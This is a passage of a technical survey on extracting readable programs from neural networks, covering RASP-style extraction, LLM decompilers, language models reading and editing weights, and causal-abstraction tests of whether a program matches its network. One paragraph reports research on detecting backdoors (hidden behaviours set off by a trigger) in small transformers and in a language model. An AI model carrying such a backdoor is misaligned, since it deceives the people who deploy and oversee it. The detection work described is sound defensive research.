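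When the method worked, the program usually shrank enormously. The most dramatic case was a four-layer model that finds the most common letter in a string. Its translation fell from 16,201,616 lines to three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp == out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line computes each symbol's share of the sequence so far. For "obro", with one marker before the string and one after it, `o` has a share of 2/6 and `b` and `r` have 1/6 each. The second line turns these shares into output scores and ignores the markers, so the program outputs `o`. A one-layer model for the same task gave an equivalent program.

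Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also trained the one-layer version ten times from different random starting points. Pruning the ten networks left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks gave the same final program. The program does not specify which heads perform the computation, so it omits some of the differences that arise by chance in training.

### The copying program

Another model copies a string of numbers in which no number occurs twice. Given a start marker, the numbers 1 3 4 2 and a separator, it should produce 1 3 4 2 and then an end marker. Without its special rules for markers, the extracted program is:

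```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp == out))
logits2 = project(op=bias)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store the preceding symbol at every position:

| `token` | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | start marker | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

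Suppose the model has already produced 1 and 3, so the current symbol is 3. The selector `s2` selects the position where `a1` is 3, which holds 4. The variable `a2` retrieves that 4, and `logits1` makes it the next output. With 4 as the current symbol, the same lines retrieve 2.

The special rules handle the start and end of the copying. At the separator, `s2` selects the position after the start marker, which gives the first number. After the last number, 2, it selects the separator. The projection ignores separators, so the bias in `logits2` determines the output. That bias slightly favors the end marker, so the copying stops.

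Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head. Friedman and colleagues' constrained model for sequences such as `a1b2b2a` also used it. Here an ordinary network learned it, and every selector in the resulting program is a library primitive.

The program solved essentially all test inputs, and the network copied at least 99% of strings correctly in every range of lengths. The program's reported match accuracy of only 94% is therefore hard to explain.

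A harder version of the task allows repeated numbers, but no pair of neighboring numbers may occur twice. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted programs from the same model at two points in training. After 3,300 steps, the model matched the last two symbols with two separate selectors and added their scores. Later in training, an MLP combined three consecutive symbols into one variable, and a single selector compared those combinations. The model's answers were almost perfect at both points, so testing them would hardly have revealed the change in method.

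### The depth-4 bracket program

The language D4 consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with `a` as the opening bracket and `b` as the closing one. At each position, the model has to indicate whether `a`, `b` or the end of the string may come next. A finite automaton would keep the current depth in its state. The transformer counts the symbols instead:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
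new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp == out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of `a`, `b` and the start marker among the symbols so far. The function in the second line turns these shares into three scores, and a symbol is allowed if its score is positive (`sigmoid` converts each score into a separate probability). Huang, Bakalova and colleagues give the function's output for a number of inputs, including these:

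| Input so far | Share of `a` | Share of `b` | Share of start marker | Score for `a` | Score for `b` | Score for end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `aa` | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 51.2 | 7.7 | −8.0 |
| `aaaa` | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −9.6 | 6.2 | −9.1 |
| `ab` | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.4 | −32.7 | 79.6 |

From such samples they infer three rules:

- `a` is allowed if the number of `a`s minus the number of `b`s is less than four times the number of start markers.
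- `b` is allowed if there are more `a`s than `b`s.
- The string may end if the two numbers are equal.

The first rule is possible because every input has exactly one start marker, so dividing the other tokens' shares by the marker's share gives their counts. The depth can't be calculated from the shares of `a` and `b` alone, because the difference between them can be the same in a short string and a much longer one. After `aaaa`, that difference is 0.80 and the start marker's share is 0.20, so the depth is 4 and another `a` is not allowed.

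The three rules do not appear in the program. Its second line is a learned function that no primitive could replace, so the four-line program contains a small neural network that does most of the computation. The researchers' rules fit the samples well, but they have not proved that the function follows them for every possible set of shares. The function's task also gets harder as the string grows, because adding or removing one bracket has a smaller effect on the shares. In one long input where another `a` was allowed, its score was only 2.7.

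The method also worked for brackets nested up to 2 and up to 12 deep. Those models gave `a` and `b` unequal weights when counting, and their programs were somewhat more complicated. The method failed for depth 3 because the model depended on its layer normalization. There is no obvious reason why depth 3 should be harder than depths 2 and 4, so the failure probably has more to do with that particular model than with the language.

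### Length generalization and extractability

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that a transformer generalizes to longer inputs if a short RASP program can do the task. This is plausible because a rule such as "copy the symbol that followed this one last time" works at any length, while a set of special cases for short inputs does not. But the theory mainly concerned what transformers could compute, and nobody had shown that trained models contained such programs.

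Much of the theory uses C-RASP, a dialect whose programs count symbols and compare the counts, as in "there are more `a`s than `b`s so far". According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), transformers are guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express, though only under an idealized model of learning. In experiments, transformers tend to fail on longer inputs if C-RASP cannot express the task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives parity as an example.

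Huang, Bakalova and colleagues connect this theory to their own programs by proving that D-RASP computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP if it does not use `pos`, rounds its results, and restricts the numbers in its matrices in a certain way. The bracket program is an example, because comparing shares is equivalent to comparing counts.

Their experiments support the link between generalizing and having a short program. The best evidence comes from two models trained to count from one number to another. Both had one layer with four heads, and they differed only in learning rate. The method translated the model that got 94.8% of the longest inputs right, but failed on the one that got none of them right.

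Part of this link may come from the test. The program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, but a network that was perfect up to length 50 may behave erratically on longer inputs. No short program would match those answers, even if the network used a simple rule on short inputs. The researchers took six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and compared program and network only on inputs of up to 50 symbols. Three of the six could then be simplified. For the other three, making layer normalization linear still left almost no agreement with the network, so these models seem to lack a simple D-RASP program even for the inputs they get right.

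Whether a model generalizes does not strictly determine whether the method can translate it. For five of the 14 formal languages, a model generalized but the method could not translate it. The researchers also trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and found exceptions in both directions. All ten models for the harder copying task generalized, but the method translated only seven. For a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the more common bit in each, the method translated two models, although none of the ten had generalized.

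Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that one should not expect to find a short program in a model that doesn't generalize, and that its absence is a finding about transformers, not a failure of the method. This is fair, but the method differs greatly from lifting in this respect. A lifter translates a faulty program as readily as a correct one, and analysts often use lifters to find faults. The extraction method works best on models that have learned a clean rule. A program that matches a model only up to length 50 can't explain why the model fails at length 100, because the two no longer agree at that length.

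### What stands in the way of larger models

The method requires absolute position encodings, whereas many current language models use rotary ones. A rotary encoding rotates the vectors `W_Q x_i` and `W_K x_j` by angles that depend on their positions, so the score depends on the distance between those positions. The symbols and the distance then affect the score jointly, and the method would need a different table for every distance instead of the single table `Eᵀ M E`. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) studies small models with rotary encodings and still finds a distinction between heads that attend by position and heads that attend by symbol. Something like D-RASP's separate selectors may therefore exist in such models, but the derivation would have to change.

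Absolute positions have their own drawback, because any rule involving `pos` is a table with a fixed number of entries. One language in the experiments consists of all even-length strings of `a`s. The extracted program finds the position of the start marker, then uses a learned function to determine whether the distance from there to the current position is even. The program does not define "even" for positions beyond the end of the table.

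Alphabet size is also an obstacle. The largest alphabet in these experiments had about 150 symbols, while GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A single table scoring every token against every other would have 2.5 billion entries, roughly 20 times the number of parameters in the smallest GPT-2. Such a table would be readable only if it had a simple pattern, such as a diagonal, or if someone could group the tokens into meaningful categories.

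In their conference talk, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues said that a whole language model likely cannot be turned into a short RASP program, but that it may contain short subprograms. Each of their models learned one task, while a language model learns grammar, facts about the world and many different procedures from extremely varied text. Induction heads are the best reason to expect short subprograms, because researchers have found them in real language models and they work the same way as the copying program. Nobody has yet used this method to extract such a subprogram from a language model.

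## Language models as readers of machine code and of weights

The D-RASP method, like a lifter, follows translation rules that people worked out in advance. A large language model can instead read machine code or weights as text and propose a program, which other software then tests. This already works well for machine code, largely because wrong guesses are easy to detect.

### Decompilers that guess and check

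*Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a C function that splits a number into two factors as close together as possible. For 10, it returns 5 and 2. An earlier neural decompiler, LLM4Decompile, turned the compiled function into tidy C code but left out the test that the two numbers multiply to the original, so its version returns 3 and 3 for 10.

Decaf guards against such errors in four steps:

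1. Ghidra produces C code that is usually correct but hard to read.
2. A language model with 22 billion parameters rewrites this code 32 times, with some randomness so that the versions differ.
3. A compiler compiles every version, and Decaf discards those that fail.
4. If a version compiles to the same bytes as the original function, Decaf picks it. Otherwise a second language model compares the assembly code and picks the version most likely to behave the same way.

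Decaf's first choice for the factoring function is correct, but it is named `get_shape` and stores the factors as the columns and rows of an image. The original program put them in an array and had no reference to an image. Both versions do the same thing, so recompiling and testing can't show that the names are invented.

These are the results for functions from real software, compiled with optimization and stripped of names:

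| | Passes all tests | Recompiles to identical bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, with declarations added | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Decaf, one version | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| Decaf, chosen from 32 versions | 83.9% | 70.9% |

Ghidra's code is nearly as often correct, so the language model mainly adds readability. Its output is noticeably closer to the original source text.

A byte-for-byte match is much stronger evidence than a passed test, because identical instructions behave identically on every input. However, the comparison ignores addresses that a later step fills in, so a matching version could still refer to the wrong function or variable. A match also requires the original compiler. When Shypula and colleagues used Clang in place of GCC, no version matched exactly, and the share that passed the tests fell to 70.5%.

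*ATLAS* applies a similar loop to LLVM's intermediate representation. A language model writes a draft, and LLVM's checker looks for errors such as inconsistent types. If the draft compiles, the system runs it on tests. The model uses any error messages to repair the code, up to five times. On 164 small programs compiled for x86-64, this raised the share that passed their tests from 56.9% to 94.5%.

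The repair loop apparently used the same tests that determined the score, so the 88.0% that ATLAS reached without any tests in the loop may be the fairer figure. ATLAS can also make its own tests by running the original binary and the lifted code on the same inputs, and it scored 89.5% with these. For functions of more than 200 instructions, the pass rate was 76.9% with the full loop, compared with 10.7% for the rule-based lifter RetDec.

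Both systems depend on pairs of source and compiled code. Shypula and colleagues trained their model on about 1.3 million pairs. ATLAS looks up similar examples in a collection built from 277,012 pairs, made by compiling 69,253 functions at four optimization levels. Anyone can make more pairs by compiling more code, and the compiled code closely resembles the binaries that a decompiler will later handle.

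### Reading weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a post from MIT dated 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read, write and edit the weights of other networks without a training algorithm, which they call weight-space programming. In one reading test, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, with no tools, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also identified the other three games correctly.

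Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test three times per network in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they were using the weights to identify the game.

However, the set-up made the task easier than it sounds. The networks receive the game as a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt labels their inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure how strongly the first layer responds to each cell. The resulting picture shows Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom and the layout of Pac-Man's maze.

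Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original test to see whether Astra read more than this picture. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it with a separate action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship and dodges its shots. Astra described the movement almost exactly but never identified the ship's firing, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

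In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the grid by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. With grading rules fixed in advance, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. Kundu also gave it the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. In all 15 runs, it said the training data was English, but its answers also included the attention head that copies earlier text, which it could find by multiplying weight matrices in Python. It was much better at recognizing a known mechanism than at identifying a network's training data.

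### Ahmed's audit

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tests how much of an LLM's correct answer comes from the weights and how much from familiarity with public datasets. Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights as text, without the class names.

One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. The weights into the last layer show this division, because many hidden neurons raise the outputs for one group and lower those for the other. Claude found this pattern and named the dataset with 90% confidence.

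Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. This doesn't change how the network processes an image, and its accuracy stayed at 82%. Claude again grouped the outputs correctly at their new positions, but it concluded that the groups matched the standard order and misidentified all nine class pairs it interpreted. For example, it took automobile and truck for deer and horse.

Claude made similar mistakes with other networks. It described a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude identified the output for trees as "frog" because a feature it read as dark green favored that output. It also mistook networks trained on Japanese characters for ones trained on handwritten digits. But its arithmetic was often excellent. It correctly inferred from the statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three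 updates.

Ahmed found no sign that Claude traced signals through the middle layers, and concludes that it combined local arithmetic with remembered datasets. The evidence is limited because Ahmed ran most tests only once, including the one with reordered labels, and the prompt for that test encouraged Claude to name a well-known dataset. Claude had no calculator or code, and Ahmed acknowledges that nobody may be able to follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply. Ahmed did not ask Claude to compute the output for a particular input, which would have tested tracing directly. Ahmed also did not test Astra.

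The audit shows that a correct name can be a lucky guess. Decaf's `get_shape` was the same kind of guess, but it came with code that a compiler and a test could check.

### Networks that language models write

Astra can also write a network's weights in a single reply. Takehi and colleagues gave it the rules and source code of Breakout, and the network it wrote, with 20,486 weights, scored 517. The best network of the same shape that they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 25, but Goworek and colleagues cite a published score of 679 for well-tuned training, possibly in a different set-up. In Goworek and colleagues' own three runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game did just as well, so it was not recalling weights from its training data.

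Only 815 of the weights in Astra's original network are nonzero. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Its second-layer weights are in the hundreds, so the neurons act as on/off switches. A network trained in the ordinary way on the same task uses nearly all its weights, and their typical size is 0.08.

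Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate this network back into Python. The models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both models' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

This is program extraction with perfect match accuracy, but from a network that started out as a program. The other three decompiled networks, all written by language models, also started out as programs. The result therefore provides about as much evidence about trained networks as the decompiler for Tracr's compiled transformers does.

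Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, reached a similar view of written networks by testing language models on 20 unpublished games. The models read each game's source code and had to produce a player for levels they had not seen. When they could design their own networks, the four strongest models succeeded in 68–90% of attempts. In these networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". The experiment forbade fitting and search, which favors such designs.

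The same four models solved 97–100% with ordinary Python programs. When Lehmann trained the best model's network designs from scratch, the trained networks solved 1%, so training did not find the solutions that the language model had written.

Written networks do worse where nobody knows a short program for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits:

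| Method | Test images correct |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three runs | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training of the same architecture | 96.7% |

The result can be useful in practice where a short program exists. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written weights that steer a real tractor.

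### Editing without a settled explanation

The result that attracted the most attention was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that the original model kept repeating itself and hit its length limit on 93% of answers. Astra found a direction in the residual stream that was associated with these loops and changed two layers to push the other way, which removed this obstacle without teaching the model any mathematics.

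Barry also found that choosing these changes is mostly a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Astra had searched for about eight hours, while a solver took a few minutes at most and changed an eighth as many weights.

Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which used a different method to raise the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude made the model's choice of words more random and adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. Increasing the randomness alone raised the score to about 21%.

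Two quite different edits worked, so a better score is good evidence that an edit helps but only weak evidence for the explanation that came with it. The score does not show that the editor had found the only cause of the loops, or even the main one.

### Weight Oracles

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models. In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt instead trained a language model with 3 billion parameters specifically to read weights. Their first goal was for this reader to predict a tiny transformer's output from its weights and an input. Each transformer had one layer and about 2,000 parameters. The reader received each row of a weight matrix as a separate input, tagged with the matrix it came from.

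The reader saw a different transformer at every training step, so it had to learn the calculation itself. As it learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, its accuracy on a test task stayed at about 10% (chance) for 2,000 steps, then jumped to 92% around step 2,200.

The reader could not chain several such steps together. When Kabra and colleagues asked it for the result of a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. It had learned to ignore the weights and predict the result from h, the vector that the block receives. Because the block adds its output to h, a classifier that sees only h is right 45.1% of the time.

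The researchers then broke the computation into steps. The reader carried out each of the five weight-matrix multiplications in a separate call, and ordinary code applied the nonlinear functions and normalization in between. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99.0%.

Anyone who has the weights can get the same outputs with less computation by running the transformer, so the simulation does not explain anything by itself. It does show that a language model can extract exact information from weights. But the steps were the architecture's tensor operations, and Kabra and colleagues supplied their order, so the language model did not have to discover any units.

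They next trained a reader to answer questions such as whether a network has neurons that never activate. Its training data came from about 4,400 small transformers, many with deliberate but harmless defects. They then tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger and were absent from its training. Given one network with a simple backdoor and one without, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious about 93% of the time. With four types of backdoor, some of them designed to escape detection, the figure was 81%. Starting from the reader that had learned to simulate transformers lowered that figure to 73%, so skill at simulating networks did not carry over well to diagnosing them.

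At a threshold that caught 94% of the simple backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of clean networks, and it did not identify the triggers. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters, one of them trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked out the affected model in all ten runs when the bad examples had been present throughout training, but it never found the keyword either.

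### What could replace source code and recompilation

A language model that learns to read weights needs examples with known answers. The easiest examples to make pair a task with a network trained on it. These can teach the model to recognize tasks, but they do not show the method that the network uses. Compilers such as Tracr, and language models that write networks, can provide examples in which the method is known. However, unlike the binaries people want to decompile, the networks they want to understand come from training rather than from a compiler.

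A closer substitute would be a large collection of networks with dense, trained weights but a known mechanism, like the 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues built. Kabra and colleagues' networks with deliberate defects are another example, though their known answer is a defect and not a whole algorithm. Each new pair requires a training run instead of a moment of compiling. A reader would also learn only the mechanisms that people had thought to put in, and a trained network may use others or have no short program at all, as the digit experiment suggests.

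Decaf's best check, recompiling to identical bytes, has no obvious equivalent for neural networks, because networks with different weights can yield the same program, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found. The remaining check is to run the program and the network on the same inputs, as ATLAS does with a binary. This requires the language model to produce a program that can run. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* already does this for single attention heads.

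Even informal descriptions are easier to check if the reader can run the network. A few photographs of airplanes would have shown that output 2 in Ahmed's reordered classifier was not "bird". Such tests help much less with backdoors, which are a main reason for wanting to read weights. A program that leaves out the backdoor will agree with the network on every test that doesn't include the trigger.

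## How to show that an extracted program matches its network

Researchers can support the claim that a program matches its network by comparing their answers on sampled inputs, by changing values inside both and checking that the answers still agree, or by proving it mathematically. Most program extraction so far has relied on sampling.

### Agreement on sampled inputs

Suppose a program and its network agree on 10,000 inputs drawn at random. If they really disagree on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent draws is

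`(1 − p)ⁿ`

For n = 10,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the true rate of disagreement is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. For any large sample without disagreements, this bound is about 3/n. Goworek and colleagues found no disagreement on 49,189 game states, which would give a bound of 0.006% if the states were independent draws, but states from the same game resemble each other.

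The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. For example, the three-state automaton that L* proposed for the made-up recurrent network from earlier, which was supposed to reject words containing `aa`, agrees with the network on every word of up to 14 letters. Among the 32,768 words of 15 letters, they disagree only on `ab` seven times followed by `a`. A sample of 10,000 random 15-letter words would miss that word about 74% of the time. But the automaton and the network disagree on every word of 15 or more letters that alternates `a` and `b`, starting with `a`.

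A better test is to look for inputs on which the program and the network are likely to differ, as the method of Weiss and colleagues does. A larger sample from the same distribution would help little.

### Swapping values between two runs

Two systems can agree on every input and still reach their answers differently, as a lookup table and a formula might. To compare the inner workings, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used a test known as an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The proposed program is:

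```
s = x + y
output = s + z
```

The hypothesis is that a certain group of neurons, L, holds s. One test of it uses the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6:

1. Run the program on 4, 5, 6 and note that s is 9.
2. Run the program on 1, 2, 3, but set s to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations of L.
4. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations of L with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
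5. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

One such test rules out some hypotheses but not others. The table gives the outputs to expect if L holds something else, and adds a second test in which the recorded run uses 4, 5, 9:

| What L holds | Values from 4, 5, 6 | Values from 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

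Only the second test can distinguish x + y from y + z. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of inputs. If the network gives the predicted output for every pair, and the neurons that supposedly hold z pass the same kind of test, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

The general definition requires each variable of the program to correspond to a separate part of the network, and every change to those parts to have the same effect as the corresponding change to the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation. With N for the network and P for the program, it is

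`τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(P_ω(i))`

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the program, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the program's variables. Applying i and then translating with τ must give the same result as translating with τ and then applying ω(i).

This is stronger than being able to read x + y off the neurons, because a network may contain information that it never uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a classifier trained on the activations finds such unused information.

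In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the program and the network give the same output. Because the pairs are sampled, the bound from sampling applies here too.

Trained networks seldom match a simple program at every stage. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 until it could perfectly add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could locate x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. Between those layers, a program that computes x + y first matched the network better than programs with other partial sums, but none of these programs matched it fully. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs,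 and combined several programs, each covering some of the inputs.

A high score is informative only if the program had a real chance of failing. One program was perfectly accurate in every layer, but only because it computes x + y + z in a single step and so specifies almost nothing about how the network computes the sum.

### Maps that are too flexible

The example assumed that s is stored in a group of neurons. Because features often don't align with neurons, researchers usually rotate a layer's activations, swap some of the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. A method called distributed alignment search learns a rotation for which the swaps give the predicted outputs.

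Allowing rotations seems reasonable, because rotating the residual stream and its matrices leaves a transformer's behavior unchanged. More generally, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a causal abstraction of one model carries over to a version rewritten in other variables. But a network might store a variable in a way no rotation can isolate, which is a reason to allow more complicated maps.

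Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any program that does the task is then a causal abstraction of any network that does it, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
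- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the program.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the program's variable from them. The third assumption means that there are always activations that produce the predicted output, and the map can pass these back to the network. The map therefore performs the computation that passing the test is supposed to show the network performs.

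The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory, because some architectures cannot produce every output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by showing the effect in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads that two people were together and that one gave something to the other, and it must name the recipient. The program's one inner variable records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues used a small neural network as the map and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

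One reply is that such maps should fail on new inputs. When the researchers tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. However, the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so success on an ordinary test set is not enough to show that a program matches its network.

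The other reply is to restrict the maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. This fits the idea that linear maps detect something real, but Sutter and colleagues could not formalize this intuition. A linear map would also miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store variables this way, although in 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

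Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing a program only relative to a class of permitted maps. They connect the need for this restriction to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for, especially on whether it helps predict how the system will generalize.

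This position is sensible, but an accuracy figure then means little without a description of the map. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network would provide a useful baseline.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) that even linear maps can find variables that a network does not use. In their thought experiment, a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but does not connect to anything later in the network.

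Some made-up numbers show what can go wrong. Let g be the activation of this neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the activation that controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. A sentence about one man or one woman has n = −0.5, so the verb is singular. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of the new coordinates is

`u = (g + n) / √2`

and copy u from the sentence about a woman into the sentence about a man:

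| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | singular |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | singular |
| Man, with u from the woman | 0 | 0.5 | plural |

g has no effect on the verb, but the swap makes the verb plural, as if the model used "are" for women. This happens only because u mixes g with n, so the swap carries the difference in g into n. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They found a map that exploits the same relation between gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model with no added neuron.

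Sutter, Yao and colleagues' second case is more troubling than their first, which used a rule nobody would seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggests that it may use the school method of carrying a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable. When the researchers allowed a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, copying often produced the predicted answers.

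They then deleted those two dimensions from the layer. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed the supposed carry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

The paper also recounts an earlier dispute over a similar illusion, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. In that illusion, a swap combines a direction that has no effect with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect does not by itself make an explanation wrong. Parasite features are harder to defend on those grounds, because the two directions can both be active and unrelated to each other. The intervention test can show that a program is wrong about the network's inner workings, but it cannot prove that the program is right.

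### Several programs for one network

Even without flexible maps, a network can match many programs. XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, has at least two natural formulas:

- `(a or b) and not (a and b)`
- `(a and not b) or (b and not a)`

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to check every possible subnetwork. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate programs that give the same answers but compute different intermediate values. They found 159 ways to match a program to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both programs.

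The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one explanation.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues say the results may not carry over to language models. But they also found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Some of the ambiguity is only about where the computation happens, because networks that use different connections can still give the same D-RASP program, as in the most-common-letter task.

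An explanation may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any program that succeeds will do. Uniqueness matters more for claiming that the network computes one intermediate value and not another. Choosing the simplest program does not always narrow the options to one, because several may be about equally simple.

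In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior, then check whether a variant's activations resemble its original's more than the other network's. The score is 0 if they always do and close to 1 if they don't.

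They tried this on six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each program. Four programs sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. On the task of naming the recipient, pairs of language models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families.

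Such a test could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. It can't show that a particular extracted program is the right one, because it doesn't involve a program.

### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy over all possible inputs. Since the right answer is always the output of `max`, these are also lower bounds on how often the transformers match the program `max`.

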